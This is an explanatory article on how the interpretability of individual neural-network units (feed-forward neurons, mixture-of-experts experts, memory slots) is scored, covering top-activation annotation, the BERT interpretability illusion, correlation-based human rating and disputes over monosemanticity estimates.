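# Scoring the interpretability of individual neurons, experts and memory slots

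## What a unit is and what a score measures

Interpretability research tries to find out how a neural network turns its input into its output. This is hard for large language models, which learn to predict how a text continues, because training sets their billions of numerical weights and nobody designs the steps those weights carry out. In one long-standing approach, researchers take a single small part of the network, look at the texts that activate it, and summarize them in a short explanation, such as "French legal terms" or "the year in a date". A model has far more parts than people can check by eye, so researchers also compute a score for each part that measures how well a person could understand it. They use these scores to compare methods of explaining and, more recently, to ask whether some network designs are easier to understand than others.

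A "unit" here is any single part that gets its own score. The most important units for comparing designs are neurons, experts and memory slots. They differ greatly in size and in how often they are active, but the same algebra applies to all three.

### The feed-forward layer as a sum

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. For each token in the text, it keeps a vector, a list of perhaps a thousand or several thousand numbers, and passes it through a stack of layers. Each layer computes an update and adds it to the vector. After the last layer, the model converts the vector into a probability for every possible next token.

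In a transformer, the standard design, attention carries information from one position to another, and a feed-forward layer then works on each position separately. Feed-forward layers hold about two-thirds of a transformer's parameters. Such a layer has two weight matrices, $K$ and $V$, with a simple non-linear function $f$ between them. For an input vector $x$, and leaving out constant terms,

$$\mathrm{FF}(x) = f(xK^\top)\,V = \sum_i m_i\, v_i, \qquad m_i = f(x\cdot k_i).$$

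Here $k_i$ and $v_i$ are the $i$-th rows of the two matrices, and each term of the sum is one neuron. The dot product $x\cdot k_i$ measures how closely the input matches the neuron's first set of weights, and $f$ turns that match into an activation $m_i$. The neuron then adds its value vector $v_i$, scaled by $m_i$, to the output. The value vector is the same for every input, so the input changes only how much of it is added.

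In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020) used this sum to interpret each neuron as an entry in a memory. The key $k_i$ detects a pattern in the text so far, and the value $v_i$ pushes the prediction towards certain next tokens. Their model had 16 layers of 4,096 neurons, so 65,536 entries. Graduate students read the texts that most strongly activated 160 of the keys and found at least one recognisable pattern for each key. A layer's output combines many entries rather than retrieving just one. A typical text activated hundreds of neurons in a layer, between 10% and 50% of them, and in at least about 68% of cases the layer's top-ranked token was not the top-ranked token of any single neuron in it.

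Neurons in newer models multiply two projections of the input together, a design known as SwiGLU. In *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders*, Ye, Suzuki and colleagues (2025) show that the output is still a sum of activations times value vectors. But the activation is hardly ever exactly zero, and it can be negative, in which case the neuron subtracts its value vector instead of adding it. Value vectors also differ in length, so a modest activation on a long vector can change the output more than a large activation on a short one. In one version of their method, Ye and colleagues correct for this by multiplying each activation by the length of its value vector.

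*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) gives the usual reason for scoring neurons rather than any of the infinitely many other directions in the vector space. The function $f$ acts on each neuron's coordinate separately, which gives training some incentive to align concepts with those coordinates. There is no similar incentive for the running vector that the layers add to, because one could rotate it, undo the rotation in the next set of weights, and have an identical model with different coordinates. The incentive makes it sensible to ask whether a neuron is interpretable, but doesn't guarantee that it is.

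### Experts and memory slots

In a dense layer, most units help process every token. A sparse layer holds many more units but uses only a few at a time, so a model can grow without a matching rise in computation.

The common sparse design is the mixture of experts, which replaces the feed-forward layer with $N$ smaller feed-forward networks, called experts. For each token, a router scores the experts, selects the best few and gives each of those a weight $g_i(x)$. The layer's output is $\sum_i g_i(x)E_i(x)$, with $g_i = 0$ for every expert the router did not select. Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*, define routing sparsity as the number of selected experts divided by $N$, so a smaller ratio means sparser routing. In the models they studied, it ranges from 0.25 in Mixtral-8x7B to about 0.06 in Qwen3-30B-A3B.

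A memory layer stores an explicit table of trainable keys and values. It computes a query from the token, finds the $k$ keys that best match it, turns those matches into weights that sum to one, and returns the weighted sum of the corresponding values. A memory slot is one key and its value. *Large Memory Layers with Product Keys* (2019) introduced a lookup fast enough for very large tables, and *Memory Layers at Scale* (Berges, Oğuz and colleagues, 2024) enlarged the table to as many as 64 million keys.

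Liu, Dettmers and colleagues (2023), in *Towards A Unified View of Sparse Feed-Forward Network*, put the two sparse designs into the form of the dense one. Write each expert as its own sum over neurons, multiply the router weight through, and the layer becomes

$$\sum_i g_i(x)\sum_j m^{(i)}_j v^{(i)}_j \;=\; \sum_{i,j}\big(g_i(x)\,m^{(i)}_j\big)\,v^{(i)}_j .$$

This is again one long list of value vectors with a coefficient for each. A mixture of experts is therefore a very wide key-value memory cut into blocks, and an expert is a block whose entries all share one router weight. A memory slot is a block of size one. The two still differ in how they select blocks, since a memory lookup uses the slots' own keys, whereas the usual router uses separate weights, or even a fixed rule, and not the keys inside the expert.

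Scoring a unit requires one number from it for each token. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) defines a unit as any function that takes an input and returns one number. Neurons and slots already fit this definition, but an expert does not because it returns a vector.

| Unit | How the layer selects it | What it adds to the output | Activation as one number |
|---|---|---|---|
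| Neuron in a dense layer | No selection | Activation × fixed value vector | Natural |
| Neuron inside an expert | The router selects the whole expert | Router weight × activation × fixed value vector | Natural, with or without the router weight |
| Expert | The router selects it | Router weight × a vector that changes with the input | Has to be constructed |
| Memory slot | Its own key matches the query | Lookup weight × fixed value vector | Natural, but relative to the other selected slots |

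Herbst and colleagues compute an expert's activation from the size of its contribution. They reject the router weight as a measure because a selected expert may still return a vector close to zero.

The weights of the selected memory slots sum to one, so a slot's weight can fall merely because a competing slot matched better, whereas an ordinary neuron's activation depends only on its own match. Berges and colleagues also let several layers share one pool of memory. The same slot can therefore be selected at more than one layer for the same token, and a scorer must decide whether to count it as one unit or several. In their improved version, an input-dependent gate also rescales the combined values, so the direction of a slot's contribution is no longer quite fixed.

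### How often a unit fires, and for how many things

A unit's firing rate is the share of tokens in ordinary text on which it is active. Firing rates differ widely between neurons, experts and memory slots. The neurons in Geva and colleagues' model were active on between 10% and 50% of inputs, on average. In a model like Qwen3-30B-A3B, if the router spread its tokens evenly, each expert would work on about 6% of them, and a neuron active on half of its expert's tokens would have a firing rate of 3%. Counting only the tokens that reached the expert would give 50% for the same neuron. If a memory lookup takes 32 slots from a table of about a million, the table size in many of Berges and colleagues' experiments, the average slot is active on roughly three tokens in 100,000.

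These figures depend on how "active" is defined. The older function ReLU replaces every negative number with zero, so Geva and colleagues could count the neurons above zero. SwiGLU does not produce these exact zeros. Ye and colleagues treat any positive value as active, which ignores large negative ones. Herbst and colleagues describe dense neurons as firing on almost all tokens, which is hard to reconcile with 10% to 50%. Much of the discrepancy probably comes from the change of function and the choice of cutoff.

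A unit is monosemantic if it responds to one concept and polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated ones. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) distinguishes polysemantic neurons from multifaceted ones, a term from earlier work for neurons that fire for many different types of thing. A neuron active on violins, trumpets and drums has many triggers but arguably one meaning, musical instruments. A neuron active on violins, trumpets and tax law would count as polysemantic. The definition doesn't specify how closely related the triggers must be, so there is a lot of room for disagreement about cases between these two.

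The leading account of why polysemantic neurons exist is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) uses the pigeonhole principle to argue that the concepts then cannot all have a neuron to themselves. A space of $n$ dimensions has only $n$ directions at right angles to one another, but the number of nearly perpendicular directions it can hold grows exponentially with $n$. Each concept can take one of these nearly perpendicular directions, but with some interference, since one active concept then looks like slight activity in many others. Elhage and colleagues demonstrated this tradeoff in a small network that had to store five features of differing importance in two dimensions. When the features were present most of the time, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each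 was absent from 90% of the inputs, it stored all five, spread out like the corners of a pentagon, because rare features are seldom active together and so seldom interfere.

Superposition is a claim about a whole layer, while polysemanticity is an observation about one unit, so evidence for one is only indirect evidence for the other. Their link still explains the interest in sparse designs, because a network with many more units, each reserved for a narrow range of inputs, might have less need to use one unit for several features. *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts* (2025) finds less superposition in its mixture-of-experts models than in dense models with the same number of parameters. Testing whether this also holds for full-sized language models requires a score that means the same thing for a neuron active on a third of all tokens and for a slot active on three in 100,000.

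### Three questions behind one number

A paper may report that a unit has an interpretability score of 0.4. That figure could be an answer to any of these questions:

1. Is this explanation an accurate account of when the unit is active?
2. Does the unit have any short explanation at all?
3. Does the unit do, in the model, what the explanation says?

Suppose a neuron is active on 1,000 of a million tokens of mixed web text, a firing rate of 0.1%. Its ten strongest activations all come from recipes, and someone gives it the explanation "cooking recipes". But only 400 of the 1,000 activations are in recipes, while 350 are in software guides, 200 are in furniture and repair manuals, and 50 are scattered elsewhere. The explanation is poor, and would score 0.4 if the score were the fraction of activations it fits. The neuron does have a good explanation, "the verb that opens a numbered instruction",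 which fits 950 of the 1,000. When the neuron is amplified while the model writes, the model cuts the current sentence short and starts a new line, but doesn't produce more instructions. Neither explanation describes that effect, so neither would help someone who wanted the model to write more instructions.

If the 600 activations outside recipes instead come from chess commentary and Welsh place names, "cooking recipes" still scores 0.4, but only a list would describe the neuron better. The same score can therefore come from a bad explanation of a neuron that a single phrase could describe, or from a fair explanation of a neuron that responds to several unrelated things.

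Real units behave in these ways too. Oikarinen and colleagues doubt that many neurons have a single correct explanation, partly because of polysemanticity and partly because some patterns have no ready name. They also treat input-to-activation and activation-to-output as separate functions, each of which may need its own explanation. Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, describe a unit that is active mainly on sentences about business and finance but promotes the idea of war when amplified. These behaviors make sense together as "trade war" or "bidding war", and an explanation based on only one of them would mislead. Across several models, explanations drawn from a unit's strongest activations were generally better at predicting what activates it and worse at matching its effect on the output, with gaps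 of up to 15% to 30%.

A unit can also be simple only on the output side. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) describes a feature that causes the model to produce words to do with reputation, although the inputs that activate it have no simple description. A feature here is a direction in the model's activations, which can be scored like a neuron. Geva and colleagues compared the two sides neuron by neuron. They checked whether the token that a neuron's value vector favours most was the token that came next in the text that activated the neuron most strongly. This almost never happened in the lower ten layers, and it happened for at most about 3.5% of neurons in the upper ones. That is thousands of times the rate for a random guess (0.0004%), so the two sides are related. The test is strict, since one exact token has to match, but the result gives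 little support for inferring a neuron's effect from the inputs that activate it.

### Texts, threshold and judge

Oikarinen and colleagues write a score as a function of the network, an explanation and a set of texts. Papers tend to report the score as a property of the neuron, which makes it easy to forget the set of texts. If the invented neuron were scored on a cooking website, "cooking recipes" would be a flawless explanation. Oikarinen and colleagues discuss a similar case in work on the language model BERT, where neurons looked interpretable on one dataset but seemed to do something completely different on another. They attribute this partly to the habit of looking only at the strongest activations.

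That habit is a choice of threshold. Many scores require classifying a unit as active or inactive on each token, and a common rule counts the top few percent of its activations, say 5%, as active. Every unit then has a firing rate of 5%, whatever it does in the model. The rule discards most of a dense neuron's weaker activity, while for a slot active on three tokens in 100,000, nearly all the tokens counted as active would be ones on which the slot did nothing. If the threshold for the invented neuron is high enough, only recipes remain above it, and the wrong explanation looks right again.

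Finally, a score depends on a judgment of whether the concept is present in a text. That judgment may come from a paid rater, an already labeled dataset or a language model, and it may apply to whole passages or single tokens. Marking whole passages works well for "cooking recipes", and most judges would agree on which passages qualify. But "the verb that opens a numbered instruction" applies to one token at a time, so marking whole passages would credit the neuron for every word of the manual, including the hundreds on which it was inactive.

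## People judging a unit by its strongest activations

The oldest way of scoring a unit relies on a human judge and needs no second model. A researcher runs a large collection of texts through the network, records the unit's activation on every token, and keeps the passages with the highest activations, usually 10 or 25. A person then reads these passages and looks for a common pattern. If there is one, the person writes it down as the unit's explanation, and the share of passages that fit it can serve as a score.

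### Geva and colleagues' 160 keys

Geva and colleagues, who interpreted a feed-forward layer as a memory, defined in advance what would count as a pattern. They split the model's training data, over 100 million tokens of Wikipedia text, into sentences and each sentence into prefixes, so that "I love dogs" yields "I", "I love" and "I love dogs". They then picked ten keys at random from each of the model's 16 layers and collected the 25 prefixes that activated each key most strongly.

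One graduate student in language processing read the 25 prefixes for each key. The student looked for patterns that recurred in at least three prefixes, described each pattern, and labeled it either "shallow" (a recurring word or phrase) or "semantic" (a recurring topic). The student also marked which patterns, if any, each prefix contained.

The students found 3.6 patterns per key on average, and between 65% and 80% of the prefixes fitted at least one of them. In layers 1 to 9 most patterns were shallow, and the prefixes often shared their last word. One key in the first layer had prefixes ending in "substitutes", which could mean footballers or replacement equipment. Semantic patterns became more common in layers 10 to 16. A key in layer 13 responded to ranges of time, such as opening hours, and one in layer 16 to television shows. Some patterns were both shallow and semantic, such as that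 of a layer 6 key for military texts ending in "base" or "bases".

Geva and colleagues also found evidence for the difference between lower and upper layers without using the students' labels. They took 100 keys per layer, deleted the first, the last or a random token from each key's top 50 prefixes, and measured how much the activation changed. Deleting the last token generally changed it more than deleting the first, but deleting the last token had less effect in the upper layers, as one would expect if those keys depend less on a particular final word. The experiment doesn't test whether descriptions such as "television shows" are right, and the only evidence for each key's description is one student's opinion.

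### How much three out of 25 allows

Under the three-prefix rule, a key counts as having a recognisable pattern even if the other 22 of its 25 prefixes (88%) are unrelated to that pattern and to one another. The actual results were much better, with only about five to nine prefixes per key that fit none of its patterns. But the coverage figure pools all of a key's patterns. If 16 to 20 prefixes are divided among 3.6 patterns without overlap, each pattern accounts for about five, so finding a pattern for every key doesn't show that the keys were monosemantic. One also can't conclude that the typical key was polysemantic, because overlap would raise the number of prefixes per pattern and some patterns are closely related.

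Geva and colleagues print all 25 prefixes for one key in layer 5. Of these, 21 end in the word "press", so the key would pass a far stricter rule. The student recorded a second pattern, news and the media, in four prefixes, three of which also end in "press". Three prefixes fit neither pattern.

The list also shows how much the annotation depends on the reader. The 21 prefixes include references to pressing a button, press conferences and a wrestling move called the gorilla press, so the key seems to respond to the word "press" regardless of its meaning. Two of the three leftover prefixes end in "switched", and a third with that ending would have given the key another pattern. The student marked "Groening told the press" as news-related but did not mark a prefix in which staff members "told gaming press", which looks like a mistake.

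Geva and colleagues justify the rule by saying that three matching prefixes would be unlikely in a random draw. For a pattern chosen in advance, this is easy to check. If the pattern occurs in a share $p$ of all sentences, the chance of seeing it at least three times in 25 random ones is

$$1-\sum_{j=0}^{2}\binom{25}{j}p^{j}(1-p)^{25-j}.$$

This is about 0.2% when $p$ is 1%, but 13% when $p$ is 5% and 46% when $p$ is 10%, so the rule works well only for rare patterns. The students also read the prefixes before settling on a pattern, then reported whatever recurred. Suppose a reader might notice any of 1,000 things (a topic, a word, a grammatical construction), each present in 1% of sentences. Then about two of them should recur at least three times in any 25 sentences by chance.

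*An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) measured how often readers find patterns in randomly chosen sentences. Two annotators read each set of ten sentences without knowing whether they were the ones that activated a unit most strongly or a random sample. A pattern had to fit at least three of the ten sentences. Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the sets that came from neurons and in 14% of the random sets. In another 38% of the random sets, only one annotator found a pattern.

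A single reader, as Geva and colleagues used, would therefore have found a pattern in about a third of the random sets. With 25 passages the rate would presumably be higher, because three passages can be chosen from 25 in 2,300 ways, but from ten in only 120. The strongest activations do contain real patterns, since 80% is far above 14% and the patterns covered more sentences (6.8 out of ten, against 5.1 in random sets). But a 100% pass rate under the three-in-25 rule is weaker evidence than it seems without a pass rate for random prefixes to compare it with.

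### The BERT illusion

The more serious problem Bolukbasi and colleagues found is that a neuron's top sentences can share a real pattern that holds in only one collection of text. They ran sentences from four collections through BERT: questions from Quora, two sets of passages from Wikipedia, and sentences from online novels. For neuron 221 in the last layer, the top Quora sentences all asked about the meaning of a song. In one of the Wikipedia sets, the top sentences began with a date and reported an event, such as a pilot ramming a German bomber on 15 September 1940. In the novels, they described someone pulling an object out of a pocket, a coat or a briefcase. Anyone who had looked at just one collection would have formed a clear and confident explanation that failed on the next.

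Neuron 221 was typical. Across the four collections, the annotators found an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron. They found patterns about as often in random directions in BERT's vector space, which there was no reason to think meaningful. Both annotators found patterns in 82% of those directions.

Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the illusion to three sources. One is that each collection covers only a narrow range of language. A simple linear classifier could identify a sentence's collection from BERT's vectors, so the sentences furthest along any direction will be of a different kind in each collection. Another is that BERT places similar sentences close together. The sentences furthest along a direction are therefore often neighbors, which makes them similar whether or not the direction itself represents anything. To support this, Bolukbasi and colleagues compared how similar a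 direction's top sentences are to one another with how similar they are to their nearest neighbors. The two sets of similarities overlapped more for directions with a recognisable pattern than for those without one.

The third source is the annotators, who differed widely in how readily they saw patterns. One reported 23 patterns for 40 directions, and another reported 40 patterns for 25 directions.

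A few unusual sentences also recur across many neurons' top-ten lists. In the Quora collection, the 1% of sentences farthest from the rest filled 48% of the places in these lists, and one question about a Dr. Dre lyric was in the top ten for 56 neurons. This repetition is a reason for caution when reading the lists one at a time, but it doesn't explain the illusion, which remained when Bolukbasi and colleagues removed the outliers.

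They also found evidence that some directions have a stable meaning. They divided the sentences into five bands by activation and checked whether the frequency of a given word rose or fell steadily from band to band. This happened for 23% to 30% of neuron-word pairs in any single collection. Only 1.9% of pairs showed it in all four collections, which is still far more than chance would produce. Most of the words in these patterns were common ones such as "can", "is" and "was". A reader shown ten sentences is unlikely to notice that "can" is slightly more frequent, particularly if all ten are also about songs.

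This may not carry over to neurons scored elsewhere, because Bolukbasi and colleagues use "neuron" to mean one coordinate of the vector that BERT's last layer outputs, not a neuron inside a feed-forward layer. Elhage and colleagues argued that nothing in training particularly encourages concepts to line up with the coordinates of that vector, so one would expect its coordinates to look no more interpretable than random directions. Geva and colleagues' keys might be more consistent across text collections, but their study couldn't test this because all its texts came from Wikipedia.

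A list of the strongest activations covers only a tiny fraction of a feed-forward neuron's activity. A neuron that is active on 10% to 50% of a corpus of 100 million tokens has 10 to 50 million activations, and the reader sees 25 of them. At best, the list shows how specific the neuron is when it is most strongly active. It contains no information about texts where the concept is present but the neuron is inactive. A memory slot active on three tokens in 100,000 would have about 3,000 activations in the same corpus, so 25 of them would be nearly 1%. A list of fixed length is therefore a far better sample of a rarely active unit than of a frequently active one, which makes it a poor basis for comparing the two.

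### Rating inputs across the whole range

The obvious remedy is to show people weak and zero activations as well, but this is expensive. Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Top Activations*, worked out how to make it affordable for networks that classify images. Their raters start from a finished explanation, such as "mountain goats", and select the images in which it is present. The score is the correlation between these labels and the neuron's activations over the whole image collection,

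$$\rho=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\bar a_i\,\bar c_i,$$

where $\bar a_i$ is the activation on image $i$ and $\bar c_i$ the label, both rescaled to have mean zero and standard deviation one. An explanation that fits only the strongest activations will score badly if the neuron is also active on many other things.

Labeling all 50,000 images in the collection for one explanation of one neuron would cost about $600. A small random sample is cheaper but nearly useless for a rare concept. If mountain goats appear in one image in a thousand, a sample of 180 images will usually contain none.

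*Beyond Top Activations* therefore uses importance sampling. Ideally, each image would be drawn with a probability proportional to $|\bar a_i\bar c_i|$, the size of its contribution to the correlation. The true labels are unknown before the study, so the method estimates them with SigLIP, a model that scores how well a text matches an image. One draw in five is made at random from the whole collection, so that images with wrong estimates can still appear. To correct for the biased selection, the calculation divides each image's contribution by how many times likelier it was to be drawn than in a random sample, so an image that was 50 times likelier counts for a fiftieth as much.

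On average, this cut the number of images needed for a given accuracy by a factor of about 13. The gain depends on how well SigLIP recognises the concept. For the concepts it recognised almost perfectly, about half of those tested, the error in the estimated correlation fell from 68% to 9% with 180 images per neuron. For concepts on which SigLIP did little better than guessing, *Beyond Top Activations* reports almost no gain, but no loss either.

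Paid raters on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, gave the wrong label about 23% of the time. At that rate, if a concept appears in one image in a thousand, a single rater labeling a thousand random images would wrongly mark about 230 as containing the concept and correctly mark perhaps one.

A majority vote among three raters helps less than one might hope. *Beyond Top Activations* uses Bayes' rule to calculate the probability that an image contains the concept, given the votes, the 23% error rate and a prior (the probability estimated before any votes). With a prior of 5%, two "yes" votes out of three raise the probability to only about 15%, and three out of three raise it to about 66%. A majority vote would count both cases as a yes. The prior can be the same for every image, or SigLIP can supply a separate one for each. Combining votes with Bayes' rule cut the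 number of ratings needed by a factor of about three.

Together the two techniques cut the cost of the main study from roughly $90,000 to $2,160, a factor of about 40. The study covered 100 neurons in each of two image networks, ResNet-50 and the vision transformer ViT-B-16, and compared five methods of writing explanations. Three raters judged 180 images for each of the 1,000 pairs of neuron and explanation.

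The table gives each method's average correlation, first with a 5% prior for every image, so that the labels come from the human ratings alone, and then with SigLIP's priors.

| Explanation method | ResNet-50, human ratings | ResNet-50, with SigLIP | ViT-B-16, human ratings | ViT-B-16, with SigLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear Explanations | 0.126 | 0.180 | 0.102 | 0.245 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.102 | 0.136 | 0.093 | 0.157 |
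| INVERT | 0.098 | 0.147 | 0.064 | 0.117 |
| DnD | 0.101 | 0.118 | 0.069 | 0.090 |
| MAIA | 0.088 | 0.099 | 0.056 | 0.126 |

Linear Explanations comes first in every column. Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues think this is because it is designed to fit the whole range of activations, whereas the other four methods concentrate on the highest. DnD and MAIA, which use large language models to write their explanations, did no better than the simpler methods. They sometimes produced the best description, but their descriptions were often too narrow or missed the concept.

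Linear Explanations' lead over CLIP-Dissect is not statistically significant for either network on human ratings alone, and for ViT-B-16 it nearly disappears. The lead becomes significant when SigLIP supplies the priors, but SigLIP also helped write the Linear Explanations in this study, so mistakes common to both uses could easily bias the result. Linear Explanations also came first, by small margins, in a separate test that used the explanations to find neurons that could recognise new categories of image. Their lead over the other three methods is significant even on human ratings alone.

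The low scores probably matter more than the ranking of the methods. Even the best method averaged only about 0.2. A few neurons in ViT-B-16 scored above 0.5, including one that seems to be active only on mountain goats. No neuron in ResNet-50 scored very high, and *Beyond Top Activations* attributes this to neurons that are active on many images for unrelated reasons, such as one that responds to both trains and invertebrates. Many of these explanations would surely have looked better if the raters had seen only the strongest activations.

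The savings may not carry over unchanged to language models. A rater can check 15 images in about 15 seconds, but reading 15 passages takes longer, and many explanations of language neurons concern a single token rather than the whole passage.

### What human raters still do

SigLIP alone was about as accurate as 800 human ratings per explanation, which would cost a little over $3 at $0.004 each. *Beyond Top Activations* recommends using SigLIP without human raters for anyone who can afford fewer than 100 ratings per explanation. Between 100 and 1,000 ratings, combining them with SigLIP's priors works best, and above 1,000, human ratings alone are the most accurate.

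The crossover probably occurs because an automatic judge makes the same mistake every time it runs, while the errors of independent raters tend to cancel out. Human labels can therefore reveal mistakes that rerunning the judge would not.

People can also judge a unit before anyone has written an explanation for it. Geva and colleagues' students could report one pattern or several, and Bolukbasi and colleagues' annotators could say there was none. Most automated methods first generate a one-sentence explanation and then test how well it predicts the unit's activations. Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations*, object that this makes it hard to separate the quality of the explanation from the interpretability of the unit. *Beyond Top Activations* uses human raters but has the same problem, because they too start from a written explanation.

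A language model's success with an explanation is only indirect evidence that a person could understand the unit, and the answer also depends on which person is judging. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the paid raters in the main study reached 0.27 for ResNet-50 and 0.19 for ViT-B-16. In an earlier trial on ten neurons, paid raters reached 0.40, while three of the paper's authors reached 0.77 on the same neurons. Some of the disagreement came from ambiguous or useless explanations, but the gap in the trial suggests that much of it came from carelessness or lack of knowledge. Raters without specialist knowledge may also favor simple descriptions over correct technical ones, so a unit that responds to one narrow topic in organic chemistry could look uninterpretable to them even if a chemist would easily recognize the topic.

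## When a unit counts as having one meaning

Two people can agree on every text that activates a unit and still disagree about whether it has one meaning. If a neuron activates on violins, trumpets and drums, one person might say it has a single meaning, musical instruments, while the other counts three. *Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity* finds five criteria for monosemanticity in current research, and the same unit can pass one and fail another. This became a public dispute in October 2026, after an essay estimated that about 70% of the neurons in an older language model have one main meaning. An earlier project had managed to interpret only 1.7% of that model's neurons.

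### Three rules for counting

The main options can be called the narrow rule, the offshoot rule and the list rule. Under the narrow rule, a unit passes only if one specific concept accounts for nearly all its activity. The offshoot rule also allows smaller groups of related inputs around a central concept. The list rule accepts any unit whose activity a person can describe, even if the description is a list of unrelated concepts. Any unit that passes one of these rules also passes the ones after it, so moving from the narrow rule towards the list rule can't lower the share of units that pass.

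*Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models* (2022) applied a very strict version of the narrow rule to small networks with a known set of input features. If $h_i(F_j)$ is the activation of neuron $i$ when only feature $j$ is present, the measure is (leaving out a tiny constant that prevents division by zero)

$$r_i=\frac{\max_j h_i(F_j)}{\sum_j \max(0,\,h_i(F_j))}.$$

A neuron counts as monosemantic if $r_i$ is above 0.999. A neuron with an activation of 1 on one feature and 0.001 on two others has an $r_i$ of 0.998, so it fails. According to the paper, the exact threshold is arbitrary.

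Neurons in real language models are rarely perfectly monosemantic. *Measuring Monosemanticity via Causal Scrubbing* evaluated neurons in GPT-2 small by hand and found that even promising candidates were occasionally active on tokens unrelated to their supposed concept. The paper suggests asking how monosemantic a neuron is rather than whether it is monosemantic.

*From Weights to Concepts* (2026) is much more permissive. A language model reads a list of concepts and rates from 1 to 5 how strongly they point to a single theme. It may count abstract themes and is instructed to look for indirect relationships. A list that is "mostly coherent with minor outliers" gets a 4, so outliers are treated much as they are under the offshoot rule.

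The list rule would pass even the neurons that researchers usually cite as hopeless to interpret. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) describes three that Dreyer and colleagues found in ResNet-50. One responds to lipstick and wild boars, another to clock faces, tall ground-walking birds and combination locks, and the third to hedge mazes and toy-sized terriers. A complete list would describe each neuron, but nobody would say that the neuron had one meaning.

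Even the narrow rule requires deciding which concepts to count. *The Tangled Web They Weave* (2026) illustrates this with two tiny networks that classify points on a plane. It calls one monosemantic because each first-layer neuron responds to one side of one axis, such as $x>0$ or $y<0$, and it calls the other polysemantic. The labels would swap if the points were measured along axes rotated by 45°, because a neuron that responds to $x+y$ mixes two features on the original axes but responds to only one on the rotated axes.

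A concept does not need to be something people already have a word for. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) defines a concept as a distinct, reusable unit of information that can be identified in different contexts, and explicitly includes concepts without a human name. A commenter on *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* gives the example of an entropy detector. It would respond both when a gas warms up and when two gases mix, so an observer who had never heard of entropy would call it polysemantic.

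### Cammarata's audit

Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the startup Goodfire, uses a similar argument in his essay "Neural Networks Are Already Clean", published on 15 October 2026. He thinks that most apparent polysemanticity is due to poor tools, poor explanations and observers who look for the wrong kind of concept. He helped establish the view he now rejects, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*. He co-wrote a well-known 2020 paper on neurons in image models and later started OpenAI's project to explain neurons automatically.

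According to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, Cammarata used modern AI tools to help examine a random sample of 500 of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, an early language model. He estimates that about 70% have one main meaning. The sampling error is only about four percentage points either way, which matters far less than how each neuron was judged. Bolukbasi and colleagues' annotators sometimes found patterns in random sentences, so it would help to know how often Cammarata's procedure finds "one main meaning" in a random direction.

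The other figures come from what Cammarata calls preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, a newer model. In a passage quoted by thezvi, in *I Can See Everything*, he estimates that roughly 90% of "neuron poles" have one main job, often with small related offshoots. About 7% have two related jobs, and he doesn't yet understand the remaining 2% to 4%. The 90% figure therefore uses the offshoot rule. The list rule would give 96% to 98% for the same audit, and the narrow rule would give less than 90%, with the exact figure depending on how many poles have offshoots. A technical companion paper is still to come.

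By "pole", Cammarata probably means one sign of a neuron's activation, positive or negative. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) also splits neurons by sign. On that reading, a neuron that is positive on legal texts and negative on recipes would count as two poles with one job each, rather than as one neuron with two meanings. If 90% of poles had one job and a neuron's two poles were independent, both poles would have one job in about 81% of neurons. Many of those neurons would still have two different jobs, one for each pole.

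Cammarata also reports roughly similar results for dense and mixture-of-experts models, and for models with trillions of parameters, such as Kimi K3. This is only weak evidence that the two designs are equally interpretable. When about 90% of units pass in every model, a difference is hard to detect, and a stricter rule might reveal one.

### Why 1.7% and 70% are not comparable

The 1.7% comes from a different kind of test, OpenAI's 2023 method, in which GPT-4 wrote a short explanation of each neuron and then tried to predict the neuron's activations from it. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* reports that the explanations captured more than 50% of the variance in activation for 5,203 of GPT-2 XL's neurons, or 1.7% of the total. The share of variance captured is the square of the correlation between predicted and actual activations, so a neuron needed a correlation of about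 0.71 to pass.

That test scores one particular explanation, so a neuron with a single meaning could fail because GPT-4 missed the right explanation or made bad predictions from it. Cammarata's 70% is an estimate of how many neurons have a main meaning, and he had better tools for finding one.

A neuron can also have an obvious main meaning and still fail the 2023 test with a perfect judge. Imagine a neuron that is simply on or off and is on for 1% of tokens. Its main concept accounts for 70% of those activations and related offshoots account for the rest, but the neuron is on for only half of the tokens where the concept occurs. The firing rate is then $f=0.01$, the concept's frequency is $g=0.014$, and the two coincide on a share $h=0.007$ of tokens. The correlation is

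$$\rho=\frac{h-fg}{\sqrt{f(1-f)\,g(1-g)}}\approx 0.59,$$

so the explanation captures about 34% of the variance. This neuron passes the offshoot rule and misses the 50% threshold by a wide margin. The lipstick neuron could do the opposite, because "lipstick or wild boars" might predict its activations very well. The 50% threshold is not a rule for counting meanings.

thezvi makes the same complaint about comparing 1.7% with the 90% for Qwen3-32B, a comparison that also changes the model and probably the unit. A fair comparison would apply the 2023 score to Cammarata's new descriptions of the same 500 neurons. At the old rate, eight or nine of them would pass. If several hundred passed, the improvement would be real by the original standard.

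Other evidence also suggests that the old figure understated how interpretable neurons are. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* compares neurons with the units of a transcoder, a replacement for the feed-forward layer trained to have only a few active units at a time. It finds that a model's top neuron activations are about as interpretable as the transcoder's, and that many transcoder units are near copies of single neurons. Ye and colleagues reached a similar conclusion when comparing neurons with sparse autoencoders, which represent a layer's activations using only a few active units at a time. But the transcoder result covers only the largest activations, after the rest have been removed, so it provides little evidence about the weaker ones.

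### V shapes, "diy" and "pr"

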